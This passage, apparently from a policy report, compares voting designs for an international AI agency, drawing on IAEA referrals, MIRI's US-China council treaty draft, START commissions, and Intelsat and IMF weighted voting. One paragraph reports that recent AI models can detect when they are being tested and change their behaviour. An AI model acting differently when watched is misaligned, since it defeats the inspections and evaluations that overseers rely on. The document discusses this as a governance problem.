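| North Korea, April 1993 | Finding and referral | 28 | 2 | 4 | A resolution in May asked it to let inspectors work and to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Finding and referral | 31 | 0 | 2 | No action until 2006; nuclear sanctions that October, after its first nuclear test |
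| Iran, February 2006 | Referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | A demand to suspend enrichment in July, sanctions in December |
| Syria, June 2011 | Finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | No resolution |
| Iran, June 2025 | Finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | No referral yet; earlier UN sanctions returned in September through a separate procedure |
| Iran, September 2026 | Referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto any new sanctions |

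The Board reached a decision every time, and great powers lost some of these votes. China voted against the North Korean referral in 1993. Russia and China opposed the Syrian referral and the two recent resolutions on Iran. In September 2026 only Niger voted with them (Al-Monitor, 2026). Neither country left the IAEA, which is fairly good evidence that a great power will stay on a board that outvotes it when another state is accused.

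Because abstentions did not count, the finding against Syria passed with 17 votes, less than half of the 35 members. It would have failed by one vote under a rule that required a majority of the whole Board. Under a rule that required two thirds of the whole Board, or 24 members, only the two votes on North Korea and the 2006 referral of Iran would have passed. The referral of September 2026 would have failed by one vote.

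The size of the Board's majority is a poor predictor of what the Council will do. The Board referred North Korea in 2003 with no votes against and China voting in favour, but the Council did nothing until North Korea tested missiles and a bomb in 2006. A permanent member can apparently agree that a state broke the rules and still refuse to punish it. The Board referred Iran by a smaller majority in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions within eleven months because all five permanent members had by then agreed to put pressure on Iran.

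Sanctions also helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying. The Board could not find the United States in non-compliance for leaving, since it had broken no safeguards obligation. A majority board can judge a powerful state only on duties it has accepted.

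A finding may have effects that the Security Council does not control. The IAEA board's resolution of June 2025, quoted in the Saudi Gazette, concluded that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote. It had been preparing for much longer, so the vote did not cause the attack, but the finding gave it a convenient justification. Governments on an AI board might vote more cautiously if they thought a finding could be used to justify an attack.

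The evidence was incomplete in some of these cases too. Syria let inspectors visit the site of a building that Israel had bombed in 2007, but refused a second visit after the first in June 2008. Inspectors eventually concluded from samples, satellite pictures and other information that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. The Board voted on that judgment three years after the visit. A majority can therefore act against a state that refuses access, but it may take a long time to do so.

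### The strongest members volunteer

All six cases involved non-nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. It requires only the other parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

The nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary offers instead. Under its agreement, each state lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, leaves out military sites, and can later remove a facility from the list. The agency selects only a few of these facilities, partly because it has limited money and partly because inspections there cannot show much about whether the state is making weapons, which it is already allowed to do.

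The United States announced its offer in 1967, mainly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors escaped them. The United States thereby accepted some of the inconvenience, but not the same obligation. It could generally remove a listed reactor from safeguards and then send the reactor's fuel to the weapons programme without breaching the agreement.

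The Board has therefore never had to judge any of its strongest members on the same terms as the others. We cannot tell from its record against North Korea and Syria whether 18 governments would vote that the United States had broken a rule, or whether the United States would stay in the agency if they did.

This probably also explains why the Soviet Union accepted majority voting in the IAEA after rejecting it in 1946. In 1961 it complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the Board, and it argued for equal representation for socialist, capitalist and neutral states. It did not get this but stayed in the agency anyway. The majority could outvote the Soviet Union, but it could not send inspectors to Soviet weapons plants or impose sanctions over a Soviet veto.

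An AI treaty that copied the NPT would let the United States and China continue frontier training while preventing other states from starting. That might be useful if the main danger came from newcomers, but the companies closest to dangerous capabilities are currently in the leading states. Relying on those states to volunteer for inspection would exempt the places where inspections matter most. The agency would also have trouble recruiting other states. When twelve countries were drafting the IAEA Statute in 1956, India's delegate warned that a few industrial states would dominate the Board and produce a new "colonial situation". A permanent division between states that may train frontier models and states that may not would face the same accusation.

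### AI agencies on the same pattern

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman was an early advocate of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and politicians and company heads took up the idea in 2023. The proposals have usually covered inspections in more detail than who would vote on the results.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the more detailed accounts of such an agency. Belfield's International AI Agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. It would develop safety standards, monitor companies and large data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. At first it might only check whether companies had published the documents they had promised, and begin inspecting data centres much later. He notes that the IAEA did not agree its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen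 years after its founding.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger about export controls on chips, and fears of espionage. He does not discuss seats or votes, but the choice of members would shape every vote. A board of allies would suit the United States, much as the UN Atomic Energy Commission did in 1946. It could not assure China that American companies were keeping to a limit, or assure the United States that Chinese companies were.

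The proposal differs from the IAEA mainly in its penalty. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state that failed to comply with the agency's safeguards, and they would not need to go to the Security Council first. The supply chain makes this plausible, since many steps in it depend on one to three companies, all in a handful of allied countries. A state also cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because newer chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

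Under such a scheme, the most important vote would be on whether a state complies. If the supplier countries took that vote, they would be judging their own customers and competitors. If a wider board took it, Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to stop valuable exports when other states told them to. The founding treaty would need to settle who votes.

Ho and colleagues also suggest penalties outside the Security Council. States could refuse imports of AI from countries without the agency's certification, as they can refuse flights from countries that do not meet aviation standards. Members could also lose access to AI technology or computing power. They suggest that a small group of frontier states might deal with urgent risks first, while a broader body built long-term consensus. They leave open which procedures would make the organisation both legitimate and effective, and they do not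 assign seats or votes.

Belfield distinguishes an agency like the IAEA, which inspects companies and facilities, from a body, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, that would certify national regulators. The certifying body's board would vote on whether American regulation as a whole was good enough. The United States could point to well-written laws and a competent regulator even if one company had broken the limit. A board that inspects facilities would have to decide about a particular training run, a question that is harder to avoid but also more embarrassing for the host government.

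The calls of autumn 2026 contain still less about voting. Finland and Norway want to convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds, which is the closest they come to a referral, but someone has to decide that a system has crossed one. If the institution's director can decide this, no state can veto the meeting, but if the members must agree first, one of them may be able to prevent it. The incident registry that the scientists requested in October could work without a vote if companies or governments reported to it directly, although it would not settle a dispute about whether an incident happened.

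A board modelled on the IAEA's would also need to rely on what its inspectors measure. Inspection does not change how uranium behaves, but recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that Rost (2026) stresses in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. This matters less for a limit on computing operations than for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because board members could more easily agree on electricity records than on whether a model had hidden its capabilities.

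### Would an AI board inherit the veto?

An AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly would send its hardest cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each block any sanctions against itself. Other states would know this when they joined and would have less reason to comply. Supporters of the Baruch Plan made a similar argument.

One answer is to leave the Security Council out and rely on trade. The proposals of Belfield and of Ho and colleagues both suggest something similar. This would work well against most countries, because few can make or replace advanced AI chips. It would work less well against the United States, which designs many of those chips and has a large domestic market. Other states supply essential machines and manufacturing, so they would have some leverage if they were willing to act together, but they would be threatening a country that many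 of them depend on for security.

Leaving out the Council completely would also have a drawback, because its decisions can bind every UN member, while a treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. If a country outside the AI agency began a dangerous training run, the agency could not order it to stop, and a referral to the Council might be the only route to a binding measure. It would therefore make sense to keep the referral for cases in which the permanent members agree, and to add penalties that do not depend on their agreement.

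A finding can be useful even if each state decides for itself how to respond. A government that wants to restrict an American model could defend its decision more easily after a vote by an international board than on its own suspicion. The finding also makes it harder for the accused state to present the dispute as a quarrel with one rival. But the Syrian case suggests that a finding alone is not enough, because the vote led to no Council measures and no inspection resolved the matter in the following years. Unless states have agreed in advance what a finding will lead to, most of them can support it and then do very little.

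The board could also impose its own penalties. The IAEA can withdraw assistance, and an AI agency might withdraw access to shared computing power, safety research or information about other members' systems. The United States would probably lose less from this than a smaller state would. Losing reports on what China was doing would probably hurt it most, and would also remove one of its main reasons to remain a member.

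### The test case before a majority board

Suppose the AI agency has a board of 35, chosen like the IAEA's, and follows the same procedure. The United States and China both have designated seats. The director passes the inspectors' report on the American run to the board.

If 14 states vote for a finding, 8 vote against and 13 abstain, it passes with 14 of the 22 votes cast. In this example, the United States votes no and its allies abstain. If six of the abstainers had also voted no, the vote would have been tied and the finding would have failed. American diplomats would therefore concentrate on the abstainers, several of which need American chips and will be up for election to the board again in a few years.

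The American objection about trade secrets is weaker here because members need not see the company's files. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and a host state can have its own officials accompany the inspectors. An AI agency could let a small team examine the training logs on site and tell the board only whether the run exceeded the limit. China would then vote on the team's report without seeing the logs. The United States might still suspect that some inspectors worked for foreign governments. That is a serious worry, but better security can partly address it.

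The board's past speed varied widely. In February 1993 it asked North Korea to admit inspectors to two suspicious sites within a month. After North Korea refused, the board made its finding and referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, 35 days after the request. The Council adopted a mild resolution on day 75. At that pace, an AI board could demand access in the first week and complete its finding well before the company's planned release on day 90. If the case went as slowly as Syria's, the company could train and replace several models before the vote.

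The majority would find it hard to grant the inspectors' other requests. The IAEA Board can call on a state to correct a violation, but it has no general power to forbid the sale of a product, so the AI charter would have to grant one explicitly. The Board's power to withdraw assistance would achieve little against the United States. Suspension would need the support of two thirds of all members voting in the General Conference. It would also require a persistent violation, and one illegal run, however large, might not count as one. The United States would veto sanctions in the Security Council.

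A charter that included voluntary offers would give the United States an easier way to avoid further inspection. It could remove the data centre from the list of sites it offers for inspection after the first visit, and the inspectors would then have no right to a second one. This is not possible in the test case, because every member has accepted the same limit and the same duty to declare large runs. The IAEA has never achieved such equality with its strongest members.

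Any other government could still cite the finding as a reason to keep the model out of its own market, whether or not the Security Council had acted.

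## Vetoes for the leading powers: a council of the United States and China

The opposite design gives the leading AI powers an open veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of this kind. The United States and China would run the agency together, and each could block almost any decision. The treaty's drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes a superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely be catastrophic if built with present methods. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training, possibly for decades.

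### Why keep the veto

The best argument for the veto is that only the states able to build the technology can stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Other states cannot change these timelines by voting. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a limit that the other could later rewrite with a friendly majority.

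A veto makes states more likely to join an agency, but it also makes those that join less certain to comply, as supporters of the Baruch Plan argued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a 10 per cent chance of joining an agency without vetoes and, if it joins, a 90 per cent chance of complying. The chance that it does both is 9 per cent. If a veto raised the chance of joining to 50 per cent and lowered the chance of complying to 60 per cent, the chance of both would be 30 per cent. The case for the veto depends on whether its effect on joining is this large, and nobody has measured that effect.

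A veto can also protect a strict limit. If AI companies later persuade one government to relax the rules, the other can block the change. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength of their draft.

Yet a fixed limit weakens over time. By an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once needed nine times the limit would fit within it. Keeping the limit equally strict would then mean cutting it to a ninth, and both governments would have to agree. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would slow the weakening if the restriction worked. To the extent that it failed, deadlock would favour whichever government wanted more training.

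### The Council, the technical body and its director

Article III of the draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. All "proactive" decisions need consensus. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. This body tracks chips, coordinates the monitoring of data centres and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either Council member can veto the body's decisions.

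The Director-General serves four years and can serve a second term. Dismissal also appears to need consensus, so a director who angers only one of the two governments would keep the job until the term ends. That gives the office some independence, although either government can block a second term.

If waiting for the Council would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. It is unclear from the text whether either government could end the change sooner by using its general veto over the technical body. If so, an accused government could cancel an emergency change as soon as it was made.

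For training, the two vetoes favour restraint. Article IV bans any run above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. If the Chinese inspector refuses to sign, an American company cannot legally start. A veto protects the accused when the agency needs consensus to act against them, but here it blocks training because the agency must approve a run before it starts.

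### When the accused sits on the Council

Under the draft, the United States could block some steps in a case against itself but not others:

| Step | Who decides | Could the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring of declared data centres | Nobody; the treaty requires it | Only by breaking the treaty |
| Sharing the agency's evidence with China | Nobody; the treaty requires it | Only by breaking the treaty |
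| Emergency change to a training limit | The Director-General | After thirty days, and perhaps earlier |
| Challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Calling for sanctions or requiring the surrender of chips | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Protective action by China | China | No |

Any party may request a challenge inspection, but Article X requires the Council's consensus and does not exclude the accused member, which could therefore block the inspection. If the Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The inspected state must also accept the inspectors, which would give the United States another chance to delay an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its rule that the inspected state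 cannot stop an inspection alone.

Under Article XI, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the complaining state, that state can turn to the Council. The draft does not define a "proactive" decision, but a finding that could lead to penalties is almost certainly one. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It could play that role in a dispute between Brazil and India, but if China accused the United States, the arbitrators would be the two parties to the dispute.

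The United States would find it harder to keep the evidence from China. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, and each government also does its own verification through its intelligence services. Parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers. China could therefore know a great deal about an American violation that the agency never officially found.

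### The right to act alone

Article XII sets out what China could do with this knowledge. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "protective actions" without asking the Council. Outside emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If they fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

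The acting state would not need to prove the violator's intent, because Article II requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The other parties also promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation. In 1946, American negotiators similarly suggested widening the right of self-defence to cover preparations for an atomic attack.

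The Council reviews each action afterwards, but China could veto a ruling that its own attack had gone too far. The veto would protect both the state accused of a violation and the state that attacked it.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. This argument is fairly convincing for a small state with a secret data centre, but much less so between the United States and China. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would risk nuclear war, and an American president would probably not feel bound by a promise not to retaliate. China would more likely restrict trade, try sabotage or restart its own frontier training. The drafters expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert foreign project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence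 themselves.

### Members without a vote

Other countries could join the treaty but would not get a seat on the Council. They could request inspections, raise disputes and take protective actions. They could also attend a review conference every three years and, when invited, Council sessions, but they would have no vote. Under Article XIV, an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed, so the United States and China could change the obligations of every member. The other members could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

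The same rules would be much harsher for Brazil than for the United States. If Washington and Beijing suspected a Brazilian data centre, they could order an inspection, find a violation and require Brazil to give up AI hardware. Brazil would have no say in whether the inspection took place, although it would have a say in who the inspectors were.

Article XV lets any party withdraw, with twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. A country with few chips could comply, but the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry. An American government determined to leave would therefore probably just stop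 complying.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chip clusters. These would deal with the problem of exit, but the United States would have to give China a kill switch for American data centres.

The Council can add members, and the drafters mention states with particular leverage over AI development as possible additions. Under the consensus rule, each new member would presumably get a veto too, so the founders have a reason to keep others out. MIRI describes the Council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

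MIRI's proposed limits and inspections do not depend on this voting rule. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shares most of its preamble and definitions with MIRI's proposal but has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected by region. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order a challenge inspection. If members cannot reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, they vote. The United States would lose its veto under these rules.

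### What the START commissions could settle

The United States and Russia have long experience with bodies in which each side has a veto. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each treaty had a commission where diplomats and military officers from both countries discussed problems in private. The commissions could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed.

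The commissions were useful for settling practical questions, such as which missile tests the two countries would exchange data about under New START. They were less successful with accusations. When START I expired in 2009, the US government judged that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits, but many long-standing complaints were unresolved. Under New START, Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some submarine launchers and bombers. The commission never settled this, yet both countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021.

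These disputes did little damage because the central limits were never in much doubt and neither country needed the commission's permission to inspect. New START gave each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at declared bases. The MIRI draft similarly allows automatic access to declared data centres, but its challenge inspections require the accused state's consent. Its drafters could fix this weakness and keep both vetoes, for example by giving each Council member five challenge inspections a year that the other cannot refuse.

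An older case shows how a state with a veto can be persuaded to admit a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar tracked objects in space, and years of talks in the treaty's commission achieved nothing. The United States then made the radar an obstacle to a new arms treaty that Moscow wanted. To get that treaty, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

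New START broke down without either country using a veto in its commission. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. In February, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, which had no suspension clause, but promised to respect its limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

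Withholding data in return was the main penalty available under New START, and it did not bring the inspectors back. For three years, each country relied mostly on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits. They could tolerate this because a few dozen extra warheads hardly matter to a state that already has more than a thousand deployed, but a single secret training run might matter much more.

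### The US-China dialogue

The closest thing to MIRI's council so far is the talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, together with the channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

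Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA reported that Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation during the trip. But the next day in Washington he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

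This is some evidence for the two-member design, since the same president who rejects global rules is willing to discuss rules with China, but it is weak because he has not accepted any particular limit. The understanding on military AI from the same meeting is also narrower than it first sounds. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke of all military decisions but then explained the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The two governments might easily disagree about what counts as major. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

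Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

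MIRI does not expect the two governments to sign its treaty straight away. It suggests they start with joint promises and limited transparency, then set up secure channels between officials, make confidential disclosures about major systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. By late November 2026, the two governments had agreed to create one secure channel between officials.

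### Deadlock and exclusion

One objection to two vetoes is that the Council would often deadlock. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most flexible when as few governments as possible have to approve a change. A council with two vetoes is more flexible than a larger one in which every member has a veto, but not more flexible than a board that decides by majority.

Their better answer is to put as much as possible into the treaty itself. The ban on large training runs, the monitoring of data centres and the sharing of evidence would continue during a deadlock, because none of them needs a new vote. The agency would be stuck mainly when it had to respond to something new, such as a better training method or an accusation against one of its two leaders.

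Other countries would object that the United States and China were making rules for everybody. China may also be uncomfortable running a two-member council over developing countries, since it presents itself as their voice. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomes the bilateral talks but says Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role.

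MIRI's drafters expect nearly all other states to join anyway, because they too would fear superintelligence and want security and access to AI infrastructure. Reluctant states might face sanctions. Pressure from both powers would probably work on most countries, but some countries outside the Council are hard to replace. By MIRI's own account, most AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for a vote in return for policing ASML's exports.

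Including Taiwan is harder still, because China claims it and would not accept it as an equal member. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and allow inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but under this arrangement it would have no say in changing the rules it follows, while China would.

### The test case before a two-member council

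Suppose the agency follows the MIRI draft but uses the test case's limit L, and requires both governments' inspectors to approve training runs between a tenth of L and L. The technical body sends China the electricity and chip records from the American data centre. China complains at once, and the United States replies within five days that the chips were serving customers. China then asks the Council for a challenge inspection and a finding, but the United States vetoes both, so the formal case could be over in about a week.

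If the American explanation is true, the veto has protected an innocent company from a hostile majority and kept its files private, but if the explanation is false, the company has trained an illegal model and the agency cannot officially say so.

The Director-General could still lower the training limits as an emergency measure. A change made on day 10 would lapse on day 40, fifty days before the planned release, unless the United States agreed to extend it. The lower limits might delay another training run, but the emergency power does not cover the release of a finished model.

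China would have more leverage through its own inspectors, who could refuse to approve any American run between a tenth of L and L. That would stop most legal training of new models in the United States. American inspectors would probably do the same in China. Companies in both countries would then press for a settlement, and the two governments might agree to let a small joint team read the American logs in return for a similar visit to a Chinese site. The United States would have good reason to accept if it were telling the truth.

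If it were not, China would have to decide how much it was willing to risk. It could restrict trade or try to sabotage the company's data centre, and the Council could not rule against China without China's consent. It could also abandon the limit and begin its own run of 3L. At the American company's pace, a run that began on day 90 would finish around day 210.

The other members could keep the American model out of their own markets, but they could not put the question to a vote and would have no finding to cite.

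## Weighted votes: giving the strongest member more say but not all of it

A treaty can also give the United States the most votes but still require it to win over some partners on the most important matters. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues for this design. Its main idea is that other countries can get most of the benefits of shared control by having real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs everything else.

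This bargain is plausible because the two sides care most about different things. An American government would probably hate having to ask foreigners about every contract, budget item and appointment. Its allies could accept having no say in those decisions if they had a say in whether to release a dangerous model or change the agency's rules.

About a fifth of the international organisations founded after the Second World War use weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The overview concludes that weighting attracts powerful states, but that weaker members are more at risk of exploitation and tend to comply less. These generalisations are rough, because the review is informal and partly based on conversations with language models. The International Seabed Authority does fit the pattern, since its members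 have equal votes and the United States has never been a full member.

### Intelsat in 1964

Forethought's favourite precedent is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. Governments founded it in August 1964 to build a single satellite network for the world's telephone and television traffic. Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid towards them. COMSAT, an American company, held the US share and managed the network.

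The United States had the technology to build the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the US shared control anyway. The US wanted a quick success in the space race, and a network imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union. The US also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Without a government project, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private network that mainly served rich countries.

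Votes followed expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The list of shares in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the American figure at 60.1, but the listed shares add up to 100 only with 61.0.)

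The members' committee tried to act unanimously. If it could not, a majority of votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States could carry them alone. On fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States.

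But the United States also could not pass anything on the list by itself. It had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, but these three had only 8.5 votes together, so it needed at least one European country as well.

To avoid deadlock, the founders lowered the required surplus from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not decided after sixty days on the type of satellite for the first global network, or on particular budget items, contracts and launches for it. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply exactly 8.5 votes, while Britain alone was a tenth of a vote short. The Europeans could therefore make the United States wait two months and argue its case, but they could not stop it from launching the satellites. The other ten matters, such as the charges for using the satellites, always needed the full 12.5.

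An AI agency could use the same method where delay is dangerous, for example to fix a security hole in its monitoring equipment, and keep the higher requirement for raising a training limit.

A quorum rule also protected the smaller members. The committee could not meet unless those present together had at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, so a broad enough boycott would have stopped even ordinary decisions. The members settled most questions unanimously, and we do not know how much the vote shares influenced what the losing side was willing to accept.

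### How the United States gave up its majority

The agreement of 1964 was explicitly temporary. The United States got favourable terms quickly, and in return it promised to renegotiate them later, by which time everyone expected European technology to be stronger. Until then, new members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61 per cent to no lower than 50.6 per cent, which was still a majority.

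Negotiations on a permanent agreement began in February 1969. The temporary agreement had set a target of January 1970 for the new one to take effect. That happened three years late, and the temporary agreement stayed in force until then.

Under the permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. If a member's use of the network entitled it to more, the other governors shared the excess equally. A proposal of substance could pass in either of two ways:

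- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it;
- all the governors except three supported it, however few votes they had.

With 40 per cent of the vote, the United States could block the first route alone, but not the second. On a board of 24 governors, for example, 21 could outvote the United States and two allies, so it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision. This is a good precedent for an AI agency because it gives the strongest member far more votes than anyone else without giving it a veto.

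The United States accepted this loss of control. The permanent agreement took effect once two thirds of the existing members, holding at least two thirds of the voting shares, had approved it (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The other members could not reach the required voting share without the United States. By then, the United States had already won the decisions it cared about most. It had wanted satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the Earth, and these achieved global coverage in 1969.

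Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for early control, and accepts that an American government might refuse the same trade if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

 

Intelsat bought satellites and set prices. It never had to decide whether its largest member had broken a rule, so its history is better evidence about running a joint business than about restraining a great power.

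### The IMF's 85 per cent rule

The United States holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, enough to block decisions that need 85 per cent. These are amendments to the founding treaty and changes to members' quotas, which reflect the size and openness of each member's economy and largely determine its votes. No other member can block these decisions alone.

The United States cannot pass anything alone, and it can veto only decisions that need the highest majority. Some financial decisions need 70 per cent of the vote, and it can block those only with partners who hold another 13.5 per cent.

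The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell below 15 per cent, but changing the shares requires 85 per cent of the votes and therefore American consent. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on a reform that gave emerging economies larger quotas, but it could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in December 2015.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

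His organisation would build this AI itself rather than inspect what others build. It would hire one or more companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually develop superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10^27 computing operations, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. MIRI wants to stop frontier development, while MacAskill wants one project to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments.

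Nine countries would be founders. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because of their role in making chips. China could become an ordinary member. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make Chinese membership more likely.

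Votes would follow shares in the project:

| Holder | Share (per cent) | Does the share carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", which do no frontier training of their own and do not attack members | 10 | Unclear for those that are not members |
| Later buyers | 23 | Only if the buyer is a country |

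Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include those about the values and limits built into the AI, the deployment of a model, and the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### What 52 per cent can do

The United States would carry every ordinary decision alone, because the other members together could hold at most 48 per cent of the votes.

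The strongest member would need partners on major decisions. It would have to find another 14.7 points to reach two thirds of the vote, about 66.7 per cent, and it would also need five of the eight other founders to make six out of nine. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to settle a major question on their own. Any four founders could block a major decision, so the four chip-making countries could do so together.

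These figures assume that every share carries a vote. Companies can buy shares but never get votes, and unsold shares presumably have none either. If the two-thirds rule counts only shares with votes, the American position becomes much stronger:

| Shares without votes | US share of the votes (per cent) | Further points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| The 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8 | 8.9 |
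| The 23 for later buyers | 67.5 | None |
| Both | 77.6 | None |

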